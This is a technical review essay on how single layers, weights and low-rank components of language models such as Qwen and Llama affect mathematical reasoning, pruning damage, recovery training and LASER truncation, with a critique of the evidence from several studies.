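In Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, removing certain single layers ruins the model's mathematics, while removing most of the others does far less harm. Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) report this in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, after disabling each model's layers one at a time. Qwen's critical layer, number 23 of 28, is about four fifths of the way through the network, but Llama's two, numbers 15 and 18 of 32, are near the middle, so the result doesn't fit a simple split between shallow and deep layers.

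Nepal and colleagues set every weight and bias in a layer's attention module and MLP to zero, which in a pre-norm model is equivalent to deleting the layer. Each damaged model then generated answers to 1,000 problems from GSM8K, all of MATH500 and 1,000 questions from TriviaQA. They tested four versions of each model this way: the base model, an instruction-tuned one, one distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and one trained by reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that a program can confirm.

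In most versions, removing a critical layer cut accuracy on mathematics by 60% to 80%. The same layers stood out at all five difficulty levels of MATH500 and in all seven of its subject categories. On TriviaQA, the worst loss was only 10% to 30%. Nepal and colleagues also zeroed the attention module and the MLP separately in the instruction-tuned models:

| | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
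| Layers critical for mathematics | 23, and to a lesser extent its neighbours | 15 and 18 |
| Module responsible | Both | Both in layer 15, almost only the MLP in layer 18 |
| Layers needed to write coherent text at all | 1 | The first two |

### Is the damage specific to mathematics?

Differences between layers are better evidence for localisation than the difference between mathematics and recall. Mathematics could be more fragile because a worked solution takes many more tokens than a trivia answer, but that wouldn't explain why layer 23 matters so much more than most other layers of the same model on the same problems.

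The role of the critical layers is less clear. They might be needed for any long text in which every detail has to be right, such as a computer program. The damaged models probably haven't lost language in general, because they still write fluent solutions, though with wrong arithmetic. Nepal and colleagues didn't test a long task without mathematics. However, Hinostroza and colleagues' results for OLMo also suggest a more specific role, since one of its middle blocks mattered far more for mathematical problems than for programming instructions.

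The scoring favoured recall, because a TriviaQA response counted as correct if the right answer appeared anywhere in it, whereas a mathematical solution had to reach the right final answer. The range of 10% to 30% can hardly include the very first layers, because a model that writes gibberish can't answer factual questions. Nepal and colleagues originally wrote that factual recall has no critical layers, but the abstract of the later workshop version makes only the safer claim that the losses on recall are smaller. No layer was critical for recall but not for mathematics, so this remains a single dissociation.

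### Does later training move the critical layers?

The critical layers were the same in all four versions of each model. Nepal and colleagues conclude that pretraining creates this structure and that later training builds on it. Song and colleagues claim that distillation spreads reasoning across depth, which seems to conflict with this conclusion, but in their tests the distilled Llama still failed when early and middle layers were missing.

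A layer can stay critical even if its computation changes. Zhang, Kwek and colleagues found that one MLP matrix in the last layer of the distilled Llama became much more important, by their gradient-based estimate. The two findings are compatible, since one concerns whole layers and the other a single matrix. Nepal and colleagues didn't examine models partway through pretraining, so they can't tell when the critical layers emerged.

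### Do the critical layers regroup the tokens?

To find out why these layers matter, Nepal and colleagues measured how each layer changes the way the model groups tokens. They ran a long prompt through the model once and recorded the vector of every token after each layer. The k-means algorithm then sorted each layer's vectors into 50 clusters of similar vectors. Finally, they compared each layer's clusters with those of layer 0, using normalised mutual information:

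$$\mathrm{NMI}(C,D) = \frac{I(C,D)}{\tfrac12\big(H(C)+H(D)\big)}$$

$$I(C,D)=\sum_{i,j}P(i,j)\log\frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}, \qquad H(C)=-\sum_i P(i)\log P(i)$$

Here $P(i)$ is the share of tokens in cluster $i$ of the first grouping, $P(j)$ the share in cluster $j$ of the second, and $P(i,j)$ the share in both. Suppose there are four tokens, and layer 0 puts 3 and 7 in one cluster and + and = in another. If a later layer groups them the same way, the score is 1. If it groups 3 with + and 7 with =, the score is 0, because knowing a token's old cluster doesn't help predict its new one.

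The score on mathematics dropped sharply between layers 20 and 25 in Qwen and between layers 13 and 18 in Llama, but the score on trivia hardly changed. Nepal and colleagues conjecture that early layers group tokens by type, while the critical layers relate tokens of different types to each other, as solving a problem requires.

This is weak support, and Nepal and colleagues call it exploratory. Each task had only one prompt. The mathematical prompt contained 14 problems with solutions, and the trivia prompt contained 20 questions with answers. Mathematical text mixes digits, operators, symbols and English words, whereas trivia is mostly English, so it has fewer types of token to mix. They suggest this is the likely reason the trivia curve is flat. If so, the contrast may come from the vocabulary of the prompts and have nothing to do with reasoning. The model also read finished solutions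 rather than solving the problems itself.

The measure is not very precise about location either. In Llama, the drop spans six layers, only two of which are critical. Running the same analysis on program code or on a recipe full of quantities would help separate the effect of varied tokens from that of mathematics.

### Parts whose loss breaks everything

Damage to mathematics says little about mathematics if the model can no longer do anything else. The first layers are the clearest example. Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024), in *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, measured the importance of every attention module and MLP with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members:

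$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ modules, and $v(S)$ is the model's accuracy when it has only the modules in $S$. The result is the average gain in accuracy from adding module $i$, taken over all the orders in which the modules could be added. Unlike a single removal, it can credit a module even when another module would compensate for its loss.

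Llama-3-8B has 64 such modules, which makes $2^{64}$ combinations. Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi removed at most four neighbouring modules at a time, which leaves about 250. The shortcut inflates the values, though they argue that it preserves the ranking. In each of three models, the top three modules accounted for 29% to 38% of the total. They call these modules cornerstone layers, and then removed modules singly to check them:

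| Model | Cornerstone layers | Average loss without one of them | Average loss without one other module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | First attention module, first and second MLP | 29.3% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | First attention module, first and fourth MLP | 36.7% | 0.9% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | First attention module, first and second expert layer | 23.5% | 1.3% |

Without one of these modules, the Llama models often did no better than guessing. Mixtral still did better than guessing on five of the six tasks. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which has eight alternative MLPs in each layer and uses only some of them for any given token. Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi suggest that cornerstone layers turn the raw token vectors into a form that all later layers rely on.

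The six tasks covered reading comprehension, school science and common sense, and all had fixed answer options. No middle layer of Llama-3-8B stood out on them, although layers 15 and 18 of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B are critical for written mathematics. So cornerstone layers are probably different from Nepal and colleagues' critical layers, though the comparison is weaker because the two studies used different forms of answer.

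At the extreme, a model can depend on a single weight. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that setting one such weight to zero can raise perplexity about a thousandfold and reduce accuracy to the level of guessing. In Llama-7B, this "super weight" is in the MLP down matrix of layer 2. Apple, where they did the work, reports that removing thousands of other unusually large weights, some larger than this one, does little harm.

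Yu and colleagues locate such weights by running text through the model once. Each entry of the down matrix's output is a sum, $y_i=\sum_k W_{ik}x_k$. If one input $x_j$ and one output $y_i$ are both enormous, the term $W_{ij}x_j$ probably accounts for most of the sum, so they take $W_{ij}$ to be the super weight. The huge output stays in the residual stream through the later layers, where it makes common function words such as "the" less likely. Without the super weight, the probability of these words rises sharply and the model writes nonsense.

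*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) confirmed the collapse in five models for which Yu and colleagues had published the super weights' positions. In five other models, it found no effect from removing the largest weights instead. Those models may have no super weights, or their super weights may not be among the largest weights.

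Likelihood scoring can miss severe damage, as one of the confirmed cases shows. Zeroing the super weights of OLMo-7B raised its perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024, yet its score on an easy four-option science test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. The model would seem mildly impaired if judged by that test alone, even though it could no longer write.

The super weight in Llama-7B is necessary for nearly everything the model does, but this does not show that the model stores its knowledge of English in that one number. Subramanian and colleagues also found that important weights are not necessarily good ones to train. OLMo-1B's accuracy on the same science test fell from 61% to 26% when they trained only its 4,096 largest weights, but rose from 61% to 64% when they instead trained the same number of randomly chosen weights in the down matrices.

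General damage can also look like damage to mathematics. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) identifies a handful of experts whose removal lowers performance overall, and especially in mathematical reasoning. A researcher who tested only mathematics might well have called them reasoning experts. Nepal and colleagues' layers are more convincing evidence of specialization because the models could still write fluently and answer most of the trivia questions they had answered before.

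### What happens when a layer runs twice?

Some researchers repeat layers instead of removing them. They send the residual stream through a block of layers a second time, without changing any weights. They hope that if the block performs a step of reasoning, running it again will provide an extra step.

Repeating a layer disturbs the model about as much as removing it. Removing the layer takes its contribution $f(x)$ out of the next layer's input, while repeating it adds a further $f(x+f(x))$, which is roughly $f(x)$ when the layer responds little to its own output. A layer that makes an essential contribution could therefore be sensitive to both interventions. Repetition should help only if the layer can improve on its own output, as a second round of proofreading can improve a text.

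*CircuitProbe* (Panuganti, 2026) repeated blocks of layers in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the eight models in Nepal and colleagues' study. Only one of the ten blocks tested, the three layers starting at layer 3, improved mathematics when repeated (by 5.6%) without lowering the score on a short reasoning test. Repeating the three layers starting at layer 23 left the reasoning score intact but lowered mathematics by 33.1%.

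The layers that help when repeated are thus not the layers whose removal does the most harm. But removing layer 23 and repeating a block containing layers 23, 24 and 25 both harmed mathematics while sparing another ability, which is some further evidence that this part of Qwen has a special role in mathematics. The harm from repeating the block may not come from layer 23 itself.

Panuganti's method predicts which layers to repeat from the size of each layer's change to the residual stream. It identifies an early region where the changes settle down and a region near the end where they are unusually large. Panuganti describes both regions as "reasoning circuits", but their predicted positions were nearly the same for reasoning and general calibration text, and across four languages, which suggests that they reflect a general property of the network. The positions also barely differed between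 Qwen2.5-7B and the version distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which agrees with Nepal and colleagues' finding of stability. However, Panuganti didn't repeat any layers in the distilled models.

The gains from repetition depended on the model. On 250 questions, most of them involving mathematics or logic, the scores were:

| Model | Normal | With repeated layers | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
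| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 40.0% | 42.4% | +6 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 16.4% | 26.4% | +25 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% | 60.4% | +1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.2% | 54.0% | +12 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 52.8% | 47.2% | −14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4% | 48.8% | −4 |

Panuganti concludes that repetition helps models up to about 3 billion parameters and harms those of 7 billion or more. With 250 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 8 answers, so several of these changes could be due to chance. Only two larger models were tested. Mistral also improved from 29.4% to 70.6% on the short reasoning test. All reported scores on that test are multiples of one seventeenth, so it probably had 17 questions, and Mistral's gain would be seven more correct answers.

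The benefit for small models did not appear in another test. In *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) tried running each possible block of Gemma-2-2B three times, and every choice of block lowered the score on a common-sense test. They then averaged the stream after each pass with its earlier states, which keeps it closer to what the later layers normally receive. This raised Gemma-2-2B's score on GSM8K from 25.0% to 26.0%, with a standard error of 1.2 points, and left the 9B model's score almost unchanged.

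The best blocks for this averaged repetition lay at about 40% to 60% of the model's depth. In Llama-3-8B, that range includes layers 15 and 18, but the method raised some scores and lowered others there, and Lys and colleagues report no GSM8K result for that model. Panuganti's best blocks were near the beginning of the network, so repetition did not identify the same region in both studies.

Training can make repetition much more useful. In *From Growing to Looping*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026) repeated middle blocks in models that had been grown deeper during training. This improved accuracy on some simple reasoning tasks, such as tracking the values of variables, by up to a factor of two, although the models had never run a block twice in training. *T^2MLR* (2026) describes models trained to feed a middle layer's output for one token into an earlier layer for the next token. Looping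 through only a middle block, as little as 20% of the network, often worked better than looping through all the layers.

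## What goes wrong after layers are removed, and can training repair it?

A model that scores zero on GSM8K after layers are removed may be making arithmetic errors, or it may be repeating one sentence until it runs out of tokens. Shrestha and colleagues examined which of these happens in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*. All of them had also worked on Nepal and colleagues' study of critical layers, so their results extend that study more than they independently confirm it.

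In one experiment, researchers removed one layer at a time from the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They then tested each damaged model on GSM8K maths problems, HumanEval+ Python tasks and summaries of XSUM news articles. Some layers hardly mattered, such as the early ones in Qwen and a few of the deeper ones in Llama. Removing others sharply lowered the maths and code scores, and the positions of these layers varied with the model and the task. The quality of the summaries mostly stayed steady, except where the model could no longer write properly.

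### Wrong sums in fluent text

Repetition explains some of these failures. Without layer 2, Qwen repeated itself much more and its scores fell sharply. But where the mathematics and code scores of Qwen and Llama dropped most steeply, the text usually stayed fluent. Without layer 24, Mistral repeated itself far more, but its scores held because it produced a valid answer before rambling. Repetition and wrong answers can therefore each occur without the other, although the evidence for the two cases comes from different models.

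In one of the fluent failures, Gary buys 4 chickens and later has 8 times as many, each laying 6 eggs a day. The pruned model correctly worked out that he has 32 chickens. It then planned the right multiplications but got both products wrong, giving 364 for 32 times 6 and 2,448 for 364 times 7.

Shrestha and colleagues tested arithmetic without having the model write out any steps. They used 200 problems such as (7 + 5) - 6, all with answers from 0 to 9, ended each prompt with "Answer:", and checked only the next token. They recorded how often the correct digit had the highest probability and how its log-probability changed from the intact model's. In Llama, removing layers near the middle of the network substantially lowered both accuracy and the correct digit's log-probability, and removing many of the same layers also lowered GSM8K scores. They conclude that layer removal damages arithmetic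 itself as well as the chain of steps.

The test rules out explanations that depend on writing out a solution. A model that picks the wrong digit as its first token hasn't run out of tokens, lost its place or put the answer where the scoring program can't find it. But the test is hard, and even the intact Llama gets only about 60% of the problems right. The model has to do two operations in a single pass, without first writing down the 12 as it normally would in a worked solution. A damaged model might fail because it can no longer combine two operations internally, even if it can still add 7 and 5. The chicken problem suggests that single operations fail too, but that is one example. Scoring 7 + 5 and 12 - 6 separately would help show whether they do.

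### Brackets in computer programs

Removing layer 23 from Qwen sharply increased the number of unmatched brackets in its programs. Typically, the model opened a square bracket and closed it with a round one, which stops the whole program from running. Other damaged models used variables they had never defined. Some versions of Mistral wrote malformed markers around their code, which can make a correct program count as a failure.

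Layer 23 is also the layer that Nepal and colleagues found critical for Qwen's mathematics, so its role isn't confined to mathematics. With sums and brackets, unlike summaries, often only one token is acceptable, and which one depends on details earlier in the text. This is only a guess, but the layer may help with exact continuations of this kind, which would explain why a model without it can still summarise an article.

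A model can still write syntactically valid code after heavy pruning if the layers themselves stay in place. Lim and colleagues used LayerTrim to cut the equivalent of 9 of Qwen3-14B's 40 layers from its MLPs. After pruning, 99.6% of the model's HumanEval responses contained code that compiled and defined the requested function, compared with 99.4% for the intact model.

### Loops in long reasoning

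Reasoning models write far longer solutions, and their most visible failure after layers are removed is looping. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) removed one to three of the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B and one or two of the 28 layers of s1.1-7B, which is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned on 1,000 long chains of thought. They chose the layers with the lowest Block Influence, chose the deepest layers except the last, or used LaCo, which merges neighbouring layers. They then let the models think for 512 to 8,192 tokens before answering.

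An intact reasoning model generally does better when it can think for longer. Wang and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B kept most of this benefit after losing one layer, but that its scores levelled off after it lost two or three. The smaller s1.1 was more fragile, and with two layers missing it sometimes did worse with more thinking. For Qwen3-8B, the percentage of AIME 2024 problems solved, averaged over the three removal methods, was:

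| Thinking tokens allowed | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer removed | 35.2 | 31.9 | 35.9 | 37.4 | 44.8 |
| Two layers removed | 7.8 | 10.7 | 10.7 | 12.2 | 14.8 |

With two layers removed, more thinking still nearly doubled the average score, though from a very low start, so these averages don't show a clear loss of the benefit. Most of the difference between the two rows already appears at 512 tokens, so removing the second layer damaged more than the ability to sustain a long chain of reasoning.

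Wang and colleagues counted an answer as looping if the same run of 30 tokens appeared in it at least ten times. They counted again after recovery training, which is fine-tuning meant to repair the damage.

| Damage | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B after training | s1.1-7B | s1.1-7B after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | – | 30% | – |
| One layer, lowest Block Influence | 40% | 3% | 83% | 0% |
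| Two layers, lowest Block Influence | 100% | 0% | 87% | 0% |
| Two deepest layers except the last | 87% | 3% | 63% | 0% |
| Two layers merged into others | 10% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Some loops repeat one sentence word for word. In others, the model finds a promising answer and then keeps rechecking cases it has already ruled out. Penalizing repetition during generation made the results worse. With one layer missing, the strongest penalty lowered Qwen3-8B's AIME score from 47.8 to 12.2. This drop is weak evidence about the cause of the damage, because a mathematical solution has to repeat numbers and symbols, and the penalty discourages that too.

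Training removed nearly all the loops, but accuracy stayed well below the intact model's when two or three layers were missing. For example, one problem asks for the smallest prime whose square divides $n^4+1$ for some whole number $n$, and then for the smallest such $n$. Before training, the pruned s1.1 correctly found the prime 17 and then repeated a sentence about it indefinitely. After training, it finished, but with the prime 11 and a wrong final answer. It had written that 625 leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 11 (the remainder is 9), which is the kind of slip that Shrestha and colleagues describe.

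Wang and colleagues also report that removing layers makes a model's reasoning less varied. They measure this with Self-BLEU, which is higher when the sentences in a collection are more alike. Their scores only partly support the claim. Self-BLEU rose in six of the twelve combinations of model, method and number of layers removed, and fell in the other six, including every case where they removed the deepest layers.

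The evidence for less self-correction is more consistent. In s1.1's AIME solutions, GPT-4o-mini counted how often the model checked a result, went back on an earlier step or set itself a subgoal:

| s1.1-7B, layers chosen by Block Influence | Checks | Backtracks | Subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 2.2 | 2.1 | 5.0 |
| One layer removed | 0.9 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| Two layers removed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
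| Two layers removed, then trained | 2.0 | 2.3 | 3.4 |

The researchers filtered out loops before counting how often a model checked its work or backtracked, so a model that spent most of its tokens looping had less text in which to do either. Training returned both to about their normal frequency, but the model still solved far fewer problems, so how often a model writes "wait, let me check" is evidently a poor guide to whether the check works.

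### Do the two accounts conflict?

One paper reports fluent text with wrong sums, and the other reports loops. Model family can't explain the difference, since s1.1 comes from the same Qwen model that Shrestha and colleagues damaged. Task length is a more plausible explanation, because a GSM8K solution may end before a loop develops, whereas a loop has many chances to start in a chain of thought with thousands of tokens.

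Solution length may also explain a second apparent disagreement. Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K dropped sharply only when certain layers were removed, but when Wang and colleagues removed single layers from s1.1 and tested it on AIME 2024, almost every layer seemed to matter. AIME solutions are longer, so small errors may add up more. The AIME result is also noisy, because the test has 30 problems and s1.1 solves few of them even when intact.

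The number of loops is a poor predictor of lasting damage. Wang and colleagues trained the pruned versions of Qwen3-8B lightly on 1,000 reasoning traces, using LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains small matrices added to them. The model without its two deepest layers apart from the last had looped on 87% of problems. After this training it reached 93.4 on MATH500 and 56.7 on AIME 2024. The model with two merged layers had looped no more than the intact one, but it reached only 71.8 and 16.7. Merging also changes the weights of a layer that stays, which may be why the damage lasted. (They picked the best of five learning rates for each test, so all these scores are somewhat flattering.)

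The same experiment fits poorly with the idea that deep layers carry reasoning. Removing layers 17 and 20, about halfway through the network, left the trained model with a score of at most 20.0 on AIME, while removing layers 33 and 34 left it with 56.7. Losing the late layers seems to have damaged mainly the model's writing, and a little training repaired most of that damage.

Long reasoning can survive the loss of many more weights if they are spread across the network. Monjur, Nahin and Chhabra (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of LLM Pruning for Test-Time Scaling*, used the same two models and confirmed that removing one or two layers, 3% to 7% of the weights, does serious harm. But when they used Wanda to zero 20% of the weights in every layer of Qwen3-8B, the model still scored 95.3 on MATH500, close to the intact model's score, and 56.7 on AIME 2024. They also report that light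 pruning sometimes raised scores above those of the intact models, but the clearest gains for Qwen3-8B were on AIME and another small mathematics test.

### How much does recovery training bring back?

Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from each of their three models, 7 of 28 in Qwen and 8 of 32 in the others. To make recovery as easy as possible, they had each intact model write eight solutions to every GSM8K training problem, and then trained all the weights of its pruned version on about 54,000 of these solutions. They also tried a cheaper method, in which the pruned model learned from the intact model's answers to about 90,000 general instructions and only small added matrices changed. The GSM8K scores were:

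| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 79.3 | 89.4 | 46.1 |
| Pruned, no training | 0.9 | 2.1 | – |
| All weights trained on GSM8K solutions | 51.5 | 65.2 | 11.3 |
| Added matrices trained on general instructions | 60.1 | 51.9 | 18.2 |

The paper presents training on GSM8K solutions as a favourable setting, but Llama and Mistral did better with the less demanding method. Their scores of 51.5 and 11.3 after that training therefore can't be the most those pruned models can regain. Reinforcement learning on GSM8K raised a pruned Mistral's score further still, to 28.5, before longer training lowered it again. The three models also aren't directly comparable, because Qwen lost the layers whose removal had lowered its GSM8K score least, while Llama and Mistral lost layers chosen by cosine similarity.

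After the lighter training, the pruned Llama recovered to 90% of the intact model's average on seven multiple-choice tests, but only 63% on four tests that require writing. Guessing accounts for part of this gap. WinoGrande, for example, has two options per question, so a model that guessed every answer would score about 50%, or about two thirds of the intact Llama's score of about 74%.

Training only partly restored arithmetic, even on the 200 problems that need a single digit. Pruning lowered the models' average accuracy to 29%. After training, Llama reached about 50%, compared with 60% before pruning.

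The best available evidence on whether far more training would close the gap comes from Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth, a public model that Nvidia made by removing half the layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Nvidia then trained the smaller model to imitate the original on about 94 billion tokens of text. After Shrestha and colleagues gave it some further training on instructions, it scored 23.9% on GSM8K, about half the original's score. On the one-digit arithmetic problems, removing the layers had lowered accuracy from 58% to 13%, where picking digits at random would give 10%. They report that the model still failed to recover simple arithmetic after all this training, but they give no score for it.

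Minitron lost twice the share of layers that the other models did, and its developers report much better results after additional training on mathematics and code. It also has only 16 layers, and two operations in one pass may be difficult for a network that shallow, whichever layers it kept. Without a comparison to a 16-layer model trained from scratch on similar data, its lasting weakness doesn't establish that the original model did its arithmetic in the removed layers.

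### Was the ability still there?

Suppose a pruned model recovers completely. The remaining layers may have had the ability all along and needed only to adjust to unfamiliar inputs, or the training may have built the ability anew in different weights. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) documents the second possibility in DistilBERT, a small language model. The researchers removed the neurons most closely associated with names of places and retrained the network. Neurons that responded to place names appeared again, in the middle layers as well as the later ones. Recovery therefore doesn't prove that the deleted part had no role in the ability. Partial recovery is no easier to interpret, because the training may have been too short or unsuitable, or the smaller network may lack the capacity. (Later layers can also compensate for missing ones without any training, which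 complicates the reading of the original damage too.)

Repeated sampling avoids this problem because it changes no weights. In *ShortOPD*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) removed 4 of the 36 layers of Qwen3-4B-Instruct and sampled up to 64 attempts per problem. The pruned model solved 49.0% of GSM8K problems with one attempt and 91.2% within 64, while the intact model solved 88.1% with one attempt. The paper describes the correct solutions as demoted rather than erased.

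That seems broadly right for GSM8K, though the comparison favors the pruned model, because the intact model would also solve more with 64 attempts and a faulty solution sometimes ends in the right number by luck. On the harder problems of MATH500, 64 attempts raised the pruned model's score from 17.7% to 58.6%, still far below the intact model's 89.4% with one attempt. When Zhang and colleagues removed nine layers, GSM8K accuracy fell to 1.1%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct results then barely helped, presumably because the model so rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

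A different kind of training worked much better on the model with nine layers missing. In on-policy distillation, the pruned model writes its own answers, and the intact model supplies the probabilities it would have given at every token. One round of this raised GSM8K from 1.1% to 62.7%, and three rounds raised it to 72.7%. Zhang and colleagues then repeated the first round without any mathematical prompts, but with the same total number of prompts and training steps:

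| Prompts used in training | GSM8K | MATH500 | MBPP (programming) | Summaries, rated from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, code and general | 62.7 | 42.0 | 49.8 | 7.9 |
| Code and general only | 8.0 | 6.0 | 43.2 | 7.2 |

Learning to write code and summaries again restored very little of the pruned model's mathematical ability, which suggests that the loss was not just a general difficulty with writing. Either the deleted layers had contributed something to mathematics that the training had to replace, or the remaining layers could still do the mathematics but needed mathematical text to readjust. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but it would help to measure how quickly a similar network with no mathematical ability learns from the same data. If the pruned model learned much faster, it must have kept something useful.

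Another approach is to keep the training the same and vary what the pruning removes. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *ReCal*, cut about 25% of Qwen3-8B's weights by narrowing every MLP, and chose which MLP features to keep in two ways. The first was a version of Wanda calibrated on prompts. The second calibrated the same criterion on the intact model's solutions and gave more weight to the tokens whose predictions a trial pruning had disturbed most. Both pruned models then received identical recovery training. Their average scores on three years of AIME were:

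| Stage | Wanda | Wanda with the new calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Pruned, no training | 2.2 | 25.7 |
| After training on the intact model's solutions | 36.8 | 45.8 |
| After on-policy distillation as well | 41.7 | 48.5 |

The intact model scored 61.4. Training made up for much of the initial difference between the pruned models, but not all of it. Both have the same size and shape and had the same training, so the remaining advantage must come from the features they kept. This is better evidence that particular weights matter for mathematics than a single model's partial recovery would be, but it doesn't point to any particular depth, because both models lost the same number of features in every layer.

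## Why can removing small singular components improve answers?

GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, completed nearly twice as many facts correctly after Sharma and colleagues truncated one of its weight matrices. They found the truncation with their LASER search and did no training afterwards. (The paper's term for the small components that LASER removes is "higher-order components".)

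An improvement is in one respect better evidence than damage, because removing parts of a network can disrupt it in many unspecific ways, few of which would make its answers more accurate. A rise in accuracy suggests that the remaining parts already had the necessary information and that the removed part interfered with it. On a test with only two possible answers, however, accuracy can also rise without the model using any information about the question.

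### What did LASER improve?

For most tests, Sharma and colleagues searched over the input and output matrices of every MLP and seven fractions of the rank to keep, from 90% down to 1%, which makes 392 combinations for GPT-J. They picked the best combination on 20% of the questions and reported its accuracy on the other 80%.

| Test | Task | GPT-J, intact | GPT-J, truncated | Llama-2-7B, intact | Llama-2-7B, truncated |
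|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | Complete a fact, such as a person's mother tongue | 13.1 | 24.0 | 35.6 | 37.6 |
| WikidataQA | Complete a fact, such as which country borders Gabon | 51.8 | 65.9 | 59.5 | 62.0 |
| HotPotQA | Answer questions that combine several facts | 19.6 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 17.2 |
| FEVER | Judge whether a claim is true | 50.2 | 56.2 | 59.3 | 64.5 |
| TruthfulQA | Judge whether an answer is true | 54.9 | 55.6 | 50.5 | 56.2 |
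| Bios Gender | Tell a person's gender from a short biography | 70.9 | 97.5 | 75.5 | 88.4 |
| Bios Profession | Tell a person's profession from the biography | 75.6 | 82.1 | 85.0 | 86.7 |
| Epistemic Reasoning | Judge whether one sentence follows from another | 37.1 | 38.3 | 44.8 | 63.4 |

Most of these tests measure recall or classification, and none requires the model to write out a solution, although the paper's subtitle refers to improved reasoning. HotPotQA comes closest to requiring several steps, and accuracy on it hardly changed. Sharma and colleagues also truncated a small transformer that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game that requires planning. The share of puzzles it solved rose from 50.7% to 53%.

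The apparent exception, Llama-2's gain of 18.6 points on Epistemic Reasoning, may not reflect better reasoning. A typical question asks whether "James thinks that there is milk in the fridge" follows from "Emma knows that James thinks that there is milk in the fridge". The model's answer is whichever of two labels it finds more probable. GPT-J and RoBERTa, which is older and much smaller, both scored exactly 37.1 when intact. Two such different models are unlikely to have reached the same score by reasoning. They probably both gave the same label to almost every question, and that label is right 37.1% of the time. Always giving the other label would score 62.9, only half a point less than Llama-2 scored after truncation.

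*Compress to Impress* (Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up paper with Sharma as a co-author, strengthens this suspicion. It repeated the search on GPT-J but chose the truncation using 100 random questions instead of the first 20% of the dataset. The score on Epistemic Reasoning rose from 38.3 to 62.6, and two other variants of the method both scored 62.9. The paper attributes the lower score to the first 20% being noisy and misleading. A switch from one default answer to the other would explain the scores at least as well. Testing on held-out questions can't rule this out, because a better default would also raise the score on new questions.

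The gain on Bios Gender is harder to dismiss, since a model that always named the same gender would be unlikely to score 97.5%. GPT-J must have used the biographies. Yet truncation raised its average loss on the correct word from 3.86 to 4.20, meaning the word's typical probability fell from about 2.1% to 1.5%. Only the comparison between "male" and "female" improved. If the intact model leaned too far towards one of the two words, adding a constant to the other word's score might have worked just as well.

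### Late layers and rare facts

Most of the best truncations were to the input matrix of a late MLP. All eight of Llama-2's best truncations fell between layers 24 and 30, close to its last layer, 31. Five of GPT-J's eight were in its last four layers, while RoBERTa's were more scattered. On CounterFact, truncating GPT-J's MLPs was harmful in early layers but helpful from around layer 20.

GPT-J's training text, the Pile, is public, so Sharma and colleagues could count how often each CounterFact subject appeared there together with the right answer. Truncation helped most on facts that appeared rarely. Among questions the model already answered correctly, truncation also raised the share it got right in every paraphrase by about 25 percentage points. The model's perplexity on the Pile rose slightly, from 4.8 to 5.0 when they truncated an MLP input matrix and to 4.9 when they truncated an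 output matrix.

On the questions that truncation corrected, the intact model had mostly answered with a common word such as "the" or "of". When Sharma and colleagues did the reverse of LASER and kept only the small components, the model gave either a common word or a wrong answer of the right type, such as the wrong language for someone's mother tongue. They suggest that a matrix holds several conflicting answers, which produce a generic word when they are all active at once.

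The phrase "small singular components" is a little misleading, because in six of GPT-J's eight best truncations LASER kept only 1% of the rank, which removed nearly all the middle-sized components too. Zeroing the smallest individual weights in the late MLPs similarly improved results on CounterFact. Removing a layer completely could also work better than leaving its matrix intact, though not as well as truncating it. The evidence therefore suggests that certain late MLP matrices interfere with answers, but it is much less clear that their smallest components are special.

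### Why does "the" beat "Spain"?

Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, propose that late MLPs supply common words that fit the last word of the prompt, and that these drown out answers which depend on the rest of it. Their main example is the prompt "Madrid is located in". They truncated the MLP input matrix in the last layer of Pythia-1B to 1.25% of its rank and compared the probabilities of the next word:

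| | "the" | "Spain" | "a" | "southern" | "northern" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.499 | 0.079 | 0.069 | 0.023 | 0.021 |
| Truncated | 0.027 | 0.300 | 0.002 | 0.044 | 0.046 |

The word "the" often follows "in", whatever came before. Chen and colleagues call this a distributional association. To predict "Spain" after "in", the model must also take "Madrid" into account. They class any such dependence on several words as in-context reasoning, which is a very broad use of the term. Jin and colleagues would have counted predicting "Spain" as closed-book recall, the ability that declined first in their pruning experiments.

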